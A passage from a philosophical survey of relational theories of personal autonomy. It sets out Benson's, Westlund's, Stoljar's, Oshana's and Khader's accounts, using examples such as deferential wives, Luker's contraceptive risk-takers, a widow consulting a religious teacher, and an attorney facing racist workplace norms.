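The procedural tests all concern a person's relation to her own desires. Some philosophers who find the results of these tests unacceptable instead judge the norms she lives by. Marina Oshana argues that the wife's position relative to her husband prevents her from being autonomous, whatever she thinks of it. Benson and Westlund still focus on the wife's attitudes, but on those towards other people who might question her.

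In 1994 Benson described a woman who is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, treats her temperament as a sign of psychological instability and calls it hysterical. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and loses her sense of self-worth. She does not resist the change, because the reasons for it come from a scientific establishment that she and everyone around her respect.

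The woman can still reason well, and it is reasonable for her to distrust herself given what she has heard from people she takes to be experts. Benson nevertheless thinks she has lost autonomy, because he holds that autonomy requires a sense of worthiness to act. He means that a person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of the demands she thinks others might appropriately make of her. The physician's wife no longer sees herself as someone whose explanations count. If a neighbour asked why she had shouted at a party, she might tell him to ask her husband.

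The case shows how a relationship can damage someone's autonomy without changing what she wants or how she reasons, and it is more believable than the hypnotist case. People who took her explanations seriously might undo the damage by helping her regain her confidence. Charles Taylor has a similar worry about people who come to believe a demeaning picture of themselves, but Benson identifies more exactly what they lose.

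The implications of Benson's account are less clear for Hill's wife. If she believes that she is unworthy to decide things, she lacks autonomy for the same reason as the physician's wife. But Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, points out that Hill's wife seems proud of her role. She places her interests second, which suggests a low sense of her own worth, but she also believes that she has a proper part to play and plays it well. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, allows for this sort of pride. He says that autonomous people need not hold a liberal or egalitarian view of their own worth, as long as they regard themselves as competent and worthy to speak for their actions. A wife who could confidently explain why a woman's place is second might therefore be autonomous on his account.

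### Westlund on answerability

For Westlund, autonomy depends on answerability, the disposition to respond for oneself when others question one's commitments. She thinks a person can have this disposition without holding any particular opinion of her own worth.

Suppose a friend asks a woman why she gave up nursing when her husband changed jobs, and she says he thought it best. The friend asks why his opinion should settle the matter, and she says he believes husbands should decide such things. Her only reason for deferring to him is that he approves of it. Westlund calls this deep deference. The woman hears each challenge as if it were meant for her husband.

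Another woman who has given up nursing for her husband's job might say she thinks a family needs someone with the final word, because her sister's marriage broke up over constant quarrels. When the friend asks what would happen if her husband chose badly, she admits that this worries her. She defers as much as the first woman does, but she answers for it herself, so her deference need not count against her autonomy on Westlund's account.

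Westlund makes the same contrast with two imaginary fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place in their families and society. Only one of them is ready to respond to other people's criticisms, even if those criticisms don't convince her. Westlund considers only this woman self-governing. She thinks it would be wrong to assume that women who live under the same restrictions have the same psychology.

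Her condition is less demanding than it may sound. An answerable person does not have to win the argument, and she owes answers only to legitimate challenges. A woman who tells a stranger on a train to mind his own business may therefore be as autonomous as anyone. The challenges may also come from critics she only imagines, as when she lies awake thinking about what her aunt would say.

Christman, commenting on Westlund's work, suggested that because the critics a person answers to may be imaginary, answerability is really a skill, the ability to sift one's reasons properly. Other people would matter only to the extent that someone needed them to acquire it. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential woman may be as able as anyone to examine objections and construct arguments, but she does not hold herself to any expectation that she do so. An answerable person feels that she owes a suitable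 reply, and Westlund thinks this feeling already places her in a relation to others, even when she is alone.

Natalie Stoljar, another commentator, pointed out that Westlund's view implies a person can be authentic without being autonomous, and Westlund now agrees. Both fundamentalist women endorse their faith and regard it as essential to who they are, so the difference between them cannot be that only one acts from her true self. Someone's deepest convictions may be authentically hers, and she may still fail to govern herself by them if she cannot treat them as open to question.

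### The fluent defender

Stoljar objects that people who have absorbed an oppressive norm are often good at defending it. Benson's college student might explain confidently that employers and strangers judge by appearance, that she is just being realistic, and that good grooming shows respect for others. She believes she can answer for her conduct by the standards she thinks apply to her. On Benson's account, she may therefore have the sense of worth that autonomy requires, even though she spends her money on beauty treatments because she feels worthless without them. Westlund's condition does not exclude her either if she listens to criticism and replies.

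Westlund can partly answer this by distinguishing fluency in defending one's views from answerability. She thinks an answerable person is humble enough to be open to discovering that she cannot defend some of her commitments. In the same symposium, James Rocha raised the example of Clayton Bigsby, a character in a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who has written scores of books for his cause and does not know that he is black. Rocha argued that Bigsby would be autonomous on Westlund's account, even after learning his race, because he could still defend his views. Westlund disagrees because she thinks Bigsby is too confident in his arguments to consider that he might be wrong, and so is not answerable.

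Wieland, in *The Abnegated Self*, argues that people who give up their agency may still be able to give reasons for what they do, but that the reasons belong to someone else. This description fits the wife who repeats her husband's opinions, so an adviser should not take a ready answer as proof of autonomy.

These replies do not cover a student who listens carefully to her critics, admits that she might be mistaken and decides that she still cares about her looks. Westlund accepts that such a person is autonomous and says that oppression may have harmed her in other ways. Rocha finds this unsatisfying because he thinks the harm is that her values, warped by some outside process, prevent her from becoming fully autonomous. Westlund answers that her account can describe much of this harm, since oppression may destroy people's answerability more often than we would like to think.

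Westlund is right that more people may fail her test than Rocha supposes, but this does not resolve the case of the student who passes it. Rocha's strongest point is that critics can deny such a person's autonomy without disrespecting her. He proposes basing respect on the capacity for autonomy, which she plainly has, so that others may reason with her but may not coerce her. This removes one motive for counting her as autonomous, but it does not show that she isn't. The chapter *Answerability* takes the middle position that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

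Stoljar also raises an objection about people whom nobody ever challenges. People show a disposition to answer critics only when they have critics, and they develop it through education, open debate and contact with unfamiliar points of view. Where girls are barred from school, many may never develop it. Westlund replies that most cultures are varied enough to give people some basis for criticism. Even where they are not, she thinks there is an important difference between someone who would respond to a challenge and someone who would not. Most of us hold values that nobody has questioned, and we do not think ourselves unfree for that reason.

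Her reply works only for a woman who already has the disposition. Westlund's account implies that a girl who grows up without the schooling and conversation that would have given it to her may, through no fault of her own, become a woman who is not autonomous. In "Atomism," Taylor argues that people need a certain kind of society to become able to choose, and his argument applies to answerability too.

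### Whether answerability is neutral about values

Westlund calls her condition formal, or neutral about content. Benson doubts this. Someone who holds herself answerable applies to herself the standard that she ought to respond to certain criticisms. People disagree about that standard and about which challenges are legitimate. For example, some religious communities see a believer who debates her faith with outsiders as courageous, while others think she has begun to doubt.

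Westlund compares her condition for autonomy with Frankfurt's and Friedman's. On their accounts, a person can be autonomous by reflectively endorsing her desires, without endorsing the theory that this is what makes her autonomous. In the same way, a woman can be answerable without believing that people in general should be. She may insist that a wife owes nobody an explanation and still take her sister's objections seriously. Westlund concludes that people need only be answerable in practice, whether or not they approve of it.

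An autonomous person may therefore reject answerability as an ideal, but Westlund's account is still not neutral between ways of life. A community that successfully teaches its members to treat every question as a temptation makes them less autonomous on her account, and the community would not accept that description. Westlund partly concedes the point. She suspects that all formal accounts are more substantive than their defenders have thought, and doubts that a sharp line separates them from weakly substantive accounts such as Benson's.

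The concession only slightly weakens Westlund's position. Benson never thought that a modest commitment to values was a fault in a theory of autonomy, and both of them mainly want to avoid perfectionism. Westlund's condition still allows a person to conclude that she should obey, and to spend her life obeying. But an adviser who relies on this condition should admit that he values people's readiness to answer for themselves, and that some of the people he advises may not value it.

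### Obeying a religious teacher

Suppose a widow asks her religious teacher whether she should remarry, and does as he says. By Frankfurt's test, her obedience is her own if she wholeheartedly wants to be guided by him, even if she would have liked to remarry. By Christman's test, whether it is her own depends on how she would react to learning where her habit of obedience came from. She might learn that teachers in her town began requiring widows to consult them only once widows could inherit land, and this might or might not turn her against the practice. On Friedman's account, she acts autonomously if his authority is among the things she cares about most, but less autonomously than a widow who rejects the rule that she must ask.

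On Benson's account, it matters why the widow thinks she needs to ask. She can still regard herself as competent to speak for her decision if she consults the teacher because he has studied religious law for thirty years, but not if she consults him because she thinks a woman's judgement is worthless. On Westlund's account, it matters how she responds when her daughter asks why he should decide. She might say that he has advised other families well, and be willing to discuss the cases where he did not. Or she might say only that he teaches people to obey their teachers, which is the kind of answer the deeply deferential wife gave about her husband.

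Garnett distinguishes deferring to someone's judgement from deferring to his will. A patient who follows her doctor's advice normally defers to the doctor's judgement of what is good for her. If she learned that the doctor had recommended a harmful medicine out of a grudge, she would take the one the doctor really thought best. Someone who defers to another person's will treats what that person wants as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. Garnett compares this to obeying a robber, except that the deferential person puts the pressure on herself. Suppose the widow learns that her teacher privately thinks she should remarry, but told her not to because she cooks for his household. If she relied on his judgement, she will now disregard his advice, but if she defers to his will, she will stay single.

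A similar distinction applies to her family. If she stays single because she believes her young sons would suffer under a stepfather, she is acting out of love for them. If she stays single merely because her eldest son wishes it, and would do so even if she thought it bad for him, she is deferring to his will. Garnett does not think that acting out of love reduces her autonomy, however much she gives up.

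Many religious authorities claim both kinds of deference, offering trained judgement about what God requires and teaching that believers should obey them because of their office. Garnett's distinction is hard to apply to a widow who accepts both claims and has never seen them conflict. He acknowledges that relying too heavily on someone's judgement can damage autonomy, but he leaves the question of when it does to theories of testimony. If the widow defers to her teacher's will, Westlund could still regard her as autonomous, provided she answers for her obedience. Garnett could agree that she chose to obey autonomously, but he would add that the teacher now directs part of her life in her place.

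## The contraceptive risk-takers: Stoljar's case for judging the norms behind a choice

An adviser could apply every procedural test to the widow, and then Benson's and Westlund's conditions, without asking whether widows ought to consult a teacher before they remarry. Natalie Stoljar argues that a theory of autonomy cannot avoid such questions in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), her essay in the collection she edited with Mackenzie. Her main examples were real women who had unwanted pregnancies although they could have used contraception.

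### Luker's interviews

In *The Causes of Unwanted Pregnancy*, Irons (1977) writes that family planning workers in the 1970s mostly explained unwanted pregnancies in one of two ways. Some thought that women did not know enough about contraception or could not get it. Others agreed with psychoanalysts that certain women unconsciously wanted to become pregnant, perhaps to punish themselves or to prove their femininity.

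In *Taking Chances*, the sociologist Kristin Luker (1975) described middle-class, seemingly well-adjusted women who fitted neither explanation. She held open-ended interviews with women seeking abortions. Of these women, 86 per cent had used contraception effectively at some time, and more than half of those who had done so had used a prescription method.

Luker used the interviews to list the drawbacks of contraception and the benefits of pregnancy as the women saw them. Beynon-Jones (2013), in *‘We view that as contraceptive failure’*, includes among the drawbacks the side effects of hormonal drugs, regular appointments with clinicians, and having to admit to oneself, and often to a doctor, that one is planning to have sex. Pregnancy could show a woman that she was fertile, as people expected a normal woman to be, or test a man's commitment to her.

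Askelson, Spies and colleagues (2010), in *Revisiting a contraceptive risk-taking model*, summarise Luker's theory as a decision in four steps. A woman weighs the drawbacks and benefits of contraception, then those of pregnancy, and estimates how likely she is to conceive and how easily she could end a pregnancy. To use invented numbers, suppose she rates the trouble of getting and taking the pill this month as 5, and an unwanted pregnancy as 100. If she thinks her chance of conceiving is 1 in 50, the expected trouble from skipping the pill is only 2, so it is rational for her to take the risk. If her chance is really 1 in 5, the expected trouble is 20, and she should have taken the pill, although she reasoned correctly from her mistaken estimate. If she expects to get an abortion easily, or hopes that a baby would persuade her boyfriend to marry her, she will rate pregnancy below 100, and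 the risk will look better still. Luker concluded that such women decide rationally, "although often in the presence of faulty data".

Luker meant her study to suggest hypotheses for others to test, as Irons points out. When Askelson and colleagues surveyed 696 women aged 18 to 30 by telephone, those who thought an unintended pregnancy would be bad, or who saw more benefits in contraceptives, were more likely to intend to use them. This fits Luker's theory, but the survey measured only intentions and left out abortion. The researchers' predictions also improved greatly once they included women's past behavior. The survey doesn't explain why women assign the costs and benefits they do, which is the part of the theory that interested Stoljar.

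Many of those costs and benefits depend on norms about women. *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee, 2022) lists the norms Stoljar took from the interviews. Some concern sex: that women should not have active sex lives, that it is unseemly for them to plan or initiate sex, and that sex before marriage is wrong. Others concern fertility: that childbearing makes a woman worthier, that women normally bargain for marriage by proving their fertility to a man or his family, and that only a woman who can bear children is worth marrying. A woman who believes that planning sex is unseemly will see a drawback in getting a prescription for the pill, even if it is free.

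### Why Stoljar looks beyond procedure

Stoljar begins from what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee). This does not contradict Luker, because a woman chooses rationally if she serves her ends well, given what she believes, while Stoljar asks whether those ends are really hers.

A woman believes that having a child would make her a proper woman. She stops taking the pill, partly to find out whether her boyfriend will marry her, and when he leaves she has an abortion. Stoljar argues that women like her satisfy five conditions that procedural accounts have proposed. She meets a counterfactual condition, like Christman's, because she is grateful to the mother and aunts who taught her to think this way. Her decision coheres with her other beliefs and plans. She endorses her wish for a child. She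 knows herself well enough to tell an interviewer why she took the risk. No inhibiting factor, such as a drug or a threat, kept her from thinking about it.

Lee assumes that Stoljar is right about this. It is easiest to doubt that Luker's women meet the counterfactual condition, since some of them might have been furious if they had traced their shame about planning sex to a particular teacher or priest. But Stoljar needs only some women who pass every test and whose choices still don't seem fully their own.

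Stoljar explains such cases by examining the norms themselves. A woman who thinks that motherhood makes her worthier believes something false, and because she has internalised the norm, she lacks "the capacity to perceive it as false". Stoljar calls this missing ability normative competence, a skill that requires true beliefs and critical reflection on one's decisions. Her account is strongly substantive because whether a choice is autonomous depends partly on whether the norms behind it are true.

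On this view, Benson's college student is not autonomous if she thinks her worth depends on her appearance and cannot see that this is false, however well she answers for herself. Westlund, by contrast, counts her as autonomous if she is open to criticism.

The argument is less persuasive to someone who does not share the intuition. Friedman could say that the women chose autonomously, and that a society that makes women prove their fertility wrongs them by leaving them such a choice. Stoljar has to show that the wrong affects how the women choose as well as the options they have.

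It is also unclear how much one false norm reduces a person's autonomy. Nearly everyone holds some false belief about how to live, so if one were enough to undermine autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous. Stoljar can answer that the problem is the inability to recognise the falsehood. But then we need to distinguish a woman who cannot see that a norm is false from one who has never heard a good argument against it. The obvious way is to put the argument to her and listen to her reply, which is close to Westlund's test. If she considered the argument carefully and kept the false norm, Westlund and Stoljar would still disagree about whether she was autonomous, as they do about the student.

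### The fox and the grapes

Another explanation of such choices is adaptive preference, which may also be why the abused wife in Friedman's example wants to stay. In Jon Elster's classic example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a fox finds that he can no longer reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them after all. Elster thought this happens unconsciously, because it is unpleasant to go on wanting what one cannot have. He distinguished it from learning, as when a fox stops wanting grapes because he has tasted one and found it sour.

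Many writers now use "adaptive preference" more broadly, to include preferences that people hold after a lifetime of habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, one of several poor working women in India who stayed with abusive husbands. Vasanti thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Unlike the fox, she may have had no wish for something better to give up, because she may never have thought it available. Some philosophers treat adaptive preferences as the clearest examples of non-autonomous preferences. Others, including Westlund, agree with Friedman that a woman could hold such a preference autonomously.

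Luker's women do not fit Elster's example well, since most of them presumably still wanted to avoid having a child when they sought abortions. If they had adapted, it was by coming to value in themselves what men valued in a wife. How they had adapted would affect what could help them. The fox may want the grapes again if someone lowers the branch. Similarly, a woman who cares about proving her fertility only because marriage is her one route to a secure life may care less once she can earn a living, but a woman who has internalised the norm in Stoljar's sense may still believe that childlessness makes her less worthy, even on a good salary.

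### Bargaining with men who held the norm

A woman might also take the risk without having adapted her wishes or accepted the norm. She might still want something better and be choosing the best option available to her. In *Dupes of Patriarchy*, Elizabeth Sperry (2013) argues that Stoljar and others who judge women's autonomy by the values they act on cannot reliably tell such women from those who have internalised their oppression.

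Sperry suggests that the women Luker interviewed may have tested their fertility because they thought it would make them "real women", or because they knew that the men they might marry thought so. In the 1960s women had strong economic and social reasons to marry, so a woman who wanted a husband had to contend with men's values whether or not she shared them. Other interviewees hardly seem to be thinking about marriage. One stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, and Sperry sees this as a protest against deformed desires.

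Irons, who had directed counselling at Planned Parenthood in Charlotte, North Carolina, met the same difficulty. She and her colleagues there began grouping their clients' explanations under headings such as "denial of sexuality", "testing fertility" and "spouse or partner pressure". Denial of sexuality suggests a norm that the woman herself accepts, while partner pressure suggests one that her partner accepts. Testing fertility could suggest either, depending on whom she hopes to convince.

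Irons then surveyed 120 women, thirty in each of four groups: effective users of contraception, women having a first abortion, women having a repeat abortion, and women continuing pregnancies that they had called unwanted. Women with more feminist attitudes were generally better at avoiding unwanted births. But the only significant difference she found between the women having abortions and those using contraception was that the women having abortions were more "sexually regulated", or less liberated about sex. This fits Stoljar's reading of the norms against planning sex. Irons found no comparable difference in attitudes to women's rights and roles, though we might expect one if the women having abortions had more fully accepted that motherhood gives women their worth. With thirty women in each group, she could have missed a small difference.

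Later research also finds a mixture of reasons. *Attitudes toward unprotected intercourse and risk of pregnancy among women seeking abortion* reports that 42 per cent of the women had unprotected sex because they thought they could not get pregnant, 40 per cent because they had trouble getting contraception, and 38 per cent because they had not planned to have sex. When asked about their attitudes to unprotected sex, 28 per cent mentioned benefits to a partner or relationship. Women who had trouble getting contraception need better access to it, whatever they believe about motherhood.

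Stoljar can accept most of this. Sperry allows that some of Luker's women may have lacked autonomy, and Stoljar could be right about what autonomy is even if she is wrong about which of them had it. She could say that a woman who bargains with men's expectations, and recognizes them as such, has normative competence but faces bad options. Stoljar's later work on the freedom to do otherwise gives more weight to options.

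The mistake is hard to avoid in practice, however. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, the philosopher Serene Khader observes that theorists like Stoljar object to internalising oppressive norms rather than to merely acting on them, but that the two are difficult to tell apart. A girl may believe that marriage is the best way for women to be secure, and in a war or after a natural disaster she may be right. She may also believe that it is wrong for women to earn money. If she then accepts a husband, an observer cannot easily say which belief moved her, and she may not know either. Khader adds that people tend to assume that anyone who follows a "traditional" norm has not thought enough about it.

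Asking a woman about her choice does not always reveal whether she accepts the norms behind it. *I Just Wasn't Thinking* reports interviews with 45 university women who were trying to meet two competing expectations, that they put men's desire first and that they protect themselves from pregnancy. The women explained risky decisions by saying they "just weren't thinking". A woman might say this because she accepts that women should not plan sex, or because she knows that others would think less of her for planning it.

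### The man who beats his wife

Lee accepts that internalised oppression may damage autonomy but objects that Stoljar's account makes oppressors as non-autonomous as the people they oppress. Lee's example is the "macho male" described by the philosopher Diana Meyers, who expects to overpower his wife, may beat her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. This man has accepted a sexist convention and is blind to his own cruelty. By Stoljar's standard he lacks normative competence, so he is no more autonomous than a woman who risked pregnancy because she thought childbearing would make her worthier.

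This seems wrong to Lee because the man has so much more power. Other men might call him soft if he stopped beating his wife, but if the woman used contraception, people might take it as evidence that she slept around, and it might ruin her chances of marriage. Rejecting the norm would harm her far more than him. Lee also draws on Katharine Jenkins, who argues that some social positions wrong the people who occupy them. Where the law allows a husband to rape his wife, it wrongs every wife, including one whose husband would never force her. Lee concludes that the man is more autonomous than the woman, and that we may hold him liable for his conduct, whereas holding her liable in the same way would amount to blaming the victim.

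Stoljar could accept that the two are alike in the respect that interests her. Meyers herself says that the man did not adopt his role autonomously, and it is not obvious that a man who beats his wife because his father and friends did so is directing his own life. Stoljar can still blame him, because he does serious harm and could stop without giving up much. Lee objects that separating blame from autonomy in this way would leave out a proper analysis of the man's social position. But his position can affect how much we blame him without making him more autonomous.

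Lee and Stoljar disagree partly because they use "autonomy" for different things. Lee asks how far someone is an autonomous person overall, given what her society lets her do, while Stoljar asks whether a particular preference is a person's own. The man may control much more of his life than the woman does, while acting on a norm he is no more able to question than she is. To get Lee's result, Stoljar would have to add social conditions to her account of competence.

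Khader uses a similar comparison against Stoljar's whole approach. She imagines a girl who has internalised the belief that women should not earn an income and a boy who has internalised the belief that he should, because he is a boy. Both have learned what their society taught them, and Khader finds it strange to say that they differ in autonomy. Stoljar can reply that the boy is not autonomous either if his norm is also false and he cannot see that it is. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a norm undermines autonomy by being false, whether or not it is oppressive.

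### Deciding which norms are false

If false norms of any kind can undermine autonomy, a traditionalist can use Stoljar's account as easily as a feminist can. Her list includes the norm that sex before marriage is wrong, which many people accept on religious grounds and apply to men as well as women. If they are mistaken and cannot see it, they do not act autonomously when they wait until marriage. But if they are right, a woman whose parents brought her up to see nothing wrong with sex before marriage lacks normative competence.

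Stoljar can reply that a norm's truth does not depend on who judges it, and that disagreement does not show that neither side is right. Value pluralists rely on something similar, since, as Weinstock argued, they too have to tell real values from sham ones. But an adviser can act on a norm's truth only by forming a view about it, and that view may be wrong.

Stoljar could also limit her account to norms that deny women's equal worth, such as the norm that only a fertile woman is worth marrying. She would then avoid questions about premarital sex, and many religious people would agree with her about the remaining norms. But she would need to explain why false beliefs about one's own worth undermine autonomy when other false beliefs do not. The likely explanation is that they damage a woman's confidence in her own judgement, which would bring Stoljar close to Benson, who does not require true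 beliefs.

Research in Greece shows how much an adviser's judgement of a norm can matter. Beynon-Jones reports the anthropologist Paxson's finding that Greek women had historically controlled their fertility in ways that left men dominant in sexual relations. The pill challenges this arrangement because a woman has to prepare for sex, while an abortion lets her deal with a pregnancy privately afterwards. Paxson argues that family planning campaigns in Greece burdened women, because they stigmatised abortion and urged women to plan without acknowledging that planning carried a stigma too. On Stoljar's account, a nurse there would have reason to question the norm against planning with her patients, because it is false and some of them cannot see this. The nurse could not then say she was only helping them choose, and she would have to consider that a patient who agreed with her in the clinic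 might suffer for it at home.

The adviser of the woman with the job offer would have to judge whether parents and a religious teacher should decide where a grown daughter works. He might first ask whether her community expects the same of sons. If so, the rule is harder to call an oppressive norm of femininity, though it may still be false. If only daughters must obey, Stoljar's argument applies more directly. But the woman's own opinion of the rule cannot then settle the matter, because on Stoljar's account she may be unable to see what is wrong with it. If other women in her community already dispute the rule, the adviser would not have to rely on an outsider's view of her tradition, but he would still have to decide which of its members were right.

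## The woman without legal powers: Oshana's social conditions and Khader's objection

Marina Oshana, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, holds that people are autonomous only if they have actual power over the main decisions of their lives, whatever they think of the lives they lead. An adviser who shared her view would want to know what the woman with the job offer could do if she disobeyed her parents, for instance whether she could keep her own wages, rent a room and travel without anyone's permission. He would not have to decide whether daughters ought to obey their parents.

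### Power over one's own life

Oshana's best-known example is a woman living under the Taliban in Afghanistan before 2001, whom she calls "Taliban Woman". The authorities forbid her to support herself. Her husband has legal custody of their children, which will pass to his male relatives if he dies. She has no say in what schooling her daughters get or when it ends. She must wear a burqa in public, and she may travel only with a male relative and with permission from a male relative or religious elder. Any show of independence counts as heresy and brings swift, harsh punishment.

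As Herr explains in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Oshana describes the woman's state of mind as favourably as possible. The woman believes that the Quran requires her subservience, and perhaps it gives her a sense of worth. She has no weakness of will or low self-esteem, can reflect critically, and accepts her position voluntarily. She could therefore pass Frankfurt's, Friedman's and Christman's tests for autonomy, and Westlund would also count her as autonomous if she were ready to answer her critics, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous.

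Oshana's reason is that she takes autonomy to describe a whole life and to consist in "de facto power and authority" over the choices that shape it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose the woman thinks her daughter should leave school at ten, and her husband takes the girl out. She gets what she wants, but only because he wants it too. If she changed her mind the next year, the girl would still be at home. Oshana allows that the woman's decision to accept this life may have been autonomous as a single decision. Garnett similarly distinguished choosing to defer from living in deference.

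Oshana treats feudal serfs in the same way, because the lord of the manor controlled the routine business of their lives. She also says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". On her view, a man just released from prison is autonomous, provided he can reason competently, even if he would rather go back. Unlike Stoljar in her 2000 essay, Oshana does not ask whether the norms someone acts on are true.

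*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) uses an example from Oshana's book to illustrate how people with identical minds can differ in autonomy. Two submissive housewives both endorse their role, and they came to endorse it through the same psychological processes. One could get a divorce, a share of the house and a job, while the other lives in a society where a wife has no way to leave. On a procedural account they are equally autonomous, but on Oshana's account the woman who could leave is more autonomous, even if she never thinks of leaving.

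The option to leave can affect a marriage even if the wife never uses it, because a husband who knows that his wife could leave has a reason to listen to her. It also matters if she changes her mind, which neither woman can rule out. Galston made an effective right to exit a limit on what a group may do, whereas Oshana makes something like it part of the member's own autonomy. The two could support the same divorce law and still disagree about whether the wife who lacks that right directs her life.

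Oshana's account gives more weight to people's attitudes than the example of the prisoner suggests. According to Herr, Oshana also held in 2003 that an autonomous person must not be disposed to put obstacles in her own way. If so, a wife who could leave but trains herself never to contradict her husband may lack autonomy after all, and so may the prisoner if he acts on his wish to return. Oshana would then have to say which self-imposed restrictions count as such obstacles. A monk's vow of obedience and a homeowner's mortgage are both self-imposed restrictions, but few people would say that the mortgage shows a lack of autonomy.

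Herr objects to the example itself. She calls the contented woman under the Taliban a figment of Western feminists' imagination, and doubts that many women willingly accepted such coercive conditions. She cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's research, which found that most Afghan women resisted the Taliban, openly or in subtle ways. The minority who believed in the Taliban's ideology had a privileged position from which they "ruthlessly" suppressed other women. Oshana's argument survives this objection because it needs only an imaginary woman who approves of her life but has no power over it, just as philosophers need the hypnotist to test Frankfurt. But the objection does count against treating that woman as a portrait of religious women. An adviser who had her in mind might suppose, perhaps wrongly, that a client who obeys her elders has no power over them and no quarrel with them.

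### Does autonomy require equality?

John Christman objects that Oshana has built an egalitarian ideal into her definition. If a person must have this much power over her own life to be autonomous, then only an egalitarian political arrangement is consistent with personal autonomy. In Khader's reconstruction, the theorist starts with a picture of an autonomous life, lists the options such a life needs, and so ends up discounting the choices of people who want a different kind of life.

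The objection matters because Christman uses autonomy to identify the citizens whose views can make laws legitimate, and to protect people from paternalism. If only people who live as equals are autonomous, a woman who defends the hierarchy she lives under has no standing in the debate about equality. Christman imagines a woman who accepts a subservient position out of sincere religious devotion, after reflection and with no defect in her reasoning. Denying her autonomy, he says, is "tantamount to silencing" her voice (quoted by Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*).

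Oshana accepts part of this charge. According to the publisher's description of her 2006 book, she embraces the idea that her account is perfectionist in a sense, and argues that our commitment to autonomy can give way to other considerations. She also separates political autonomy, a citizen's standing in relation to the state, from personal autonomy. The devout woman can have political autonomy without personal autonomy. She may vote, campaign for male authority and live as she chooses, and a liberal society should leave room for her to do so. On this view, saying that she lacks personal autonomy because her husband runs her life does not deny her a political voice.

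How much equality Oshana's definition requires depends on how much power it requires. A cleaner may control her earnings, travel and children and still be far poorer and less influential than the people whose offices she cleans. If autonomy required only that control, Christman would be overstating his case. But Khader reads Oshana's 2006 book as requiring equal opportunities and freedom from domination. On that reading Christman is right, and nobody disadvantaged by their society's inequality can be fully autonomous.

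Diana Meyers adds that some people, whom she calls "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters", flourish by opposing the norms around them. A woman who runs a secret school for girls in her cellar would be an example. Oshana can admire her and still say that she lacks control, because an informer could end her work tomorrow. But it would be strange to call her less self-directed than someone with every legal right who has drifted into a job and a marriage without much wanting either. "Self-direction" can mean what a person does with her situation or how much the situation leaves up to her, and the woman with the school has a great deal of it in the first sense but little in the second.

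### Two uses for an idea of autonomy

Some feminists regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana treats someone in this position as a central example of diminished autonomy. Khader doubts that more examples will settle such disagreements, so she proposes to ask what feminists want the concept of autonomy for, and whether accounts like Oshana's can serve those purposes in the unjust societies we live in.

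Khader has in mind accounts on which autonomy partly consists in social conditions that are better, or more equal, than those oppressed people live under. Besides Oshana's, these include Stoljar's 2014 account and that of Maud Gauthier-Chung, who argues that the autonomy that matters in practice consists entirely in equal access to opportunities for well-being. Khader leaves out Westlund's account because answerability does not require any particular social arrangement.

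One use of the concept of autonomy is as an ideal of character. Feminists have reason to encourage autonomy because a woman who knows what she wants is more likely to question unfair treatment and to notice when she is mistaking someone else's interests for her own. Women who live autonomously also express opposition to a social order that treats them as means to other people's ends.

The other use is to limit paternalism. Khader thinks feminists should be wary of policies that burden a woman's choices for her own good, even when those choices reflect sexist norms. For example, restrictions on beauty practices might reduce the pressure on women in general, but they could also deprive disabled women of a way to challenge people who see them as sexless. They might also confirm the prejudice that women are too silly to decide for themselves. Women may depend on an unjust arrangement for their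 income or standing, and outsiders often cannot see this, so a woman who seems mistaken about her own interests may be judging accurately what she would lose from a reform.

### Lydia's choice

Khader argues that accounts like Oshana's are bad guides to conduct when people treat them as ideals of character. Having an opportunity does not settle what a person should do, since she can leave it unused. To guide conduct, the account must therefore add that autonomous people take the opportunities that make them autonomous. But oppressed people lack at least some of those opportunities, so the ideal either gives them no guidance or implies that they should act as if they had them.

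Her example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour. Lydia keeps to a certain body shape, wears expensive clothes and straightens her hair because this helps others see her as competent. She asserts her interests selectively and indirectly so that white colleagues and clients will not think her aggressive. This may get her better cases, raises and promotions. It also takes time, money and energy, requires her to suppress her feelings, and perhaps reinforces the expectation that other women of colour will do the same. Men at the firm face no such expectation, and white women do not face it in the same way.

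Lydia can advance her career by going along with norms that subordinate her, or oppose the norms to her own detriment. Which choice is better under an ideal of autonomy depends on which opportunities the ideal counts. Gauthier-Chung counts whatever opportunities bring well-being in a person's own society, although she does not offer her account as an ideal of character. If an ideal of autonomy counted the same opportunities, professional success would be one of them, and Lydia would act autonomously by straightening her hair. A feminist who held this ideal would then praise her for complying with a racist standard of beauty, and would accept the values of the people who set the standard as correct.

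If the ideal instead includes the opportunities of a more equal society, as Oshana's does, an autonomous Lydia should stop taking responsibility for her colleagues' comfort, because nobody would expect it of her in such a society. But her colleagues still expect it. Khader cites studies of emotional labour which find that people punish women who refuse to look after their needs. Lydia might lose a promotion, and a woman who reports harassment as though nobody would retaliate might lose her job. Lydia's refusal would also do little to change the norm, because norms usually change when many people act together.

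Khader argues that even if fighting injustice has always required sacrifice, feminists should not expect the victims to make most of it. Khader adds that people who recognise their oppression need not act as though it had ended. Lydia could oppose the standard by organising with other lawyers at the firm while continuing to straighten her hair.

Oshana could reply that her account describes a condition society has to provide, not an ideal of character, so its demands fall on the partners of Lydia's firm and on legislators. Similarly, a doctor can count clean water among the conditions of health without advising people who lack it to drink as if they had it. This reply would be fair if Oshana claimed none of the benefits of a character ideal. But Khader cites Oshana's own book for the claims that autonomy leads people to question their oppression and helps them distinguish their interests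 from those of the people who dominate them. Those are benefits of a character trait, which Lydia can have even at a firm that treats her badly.

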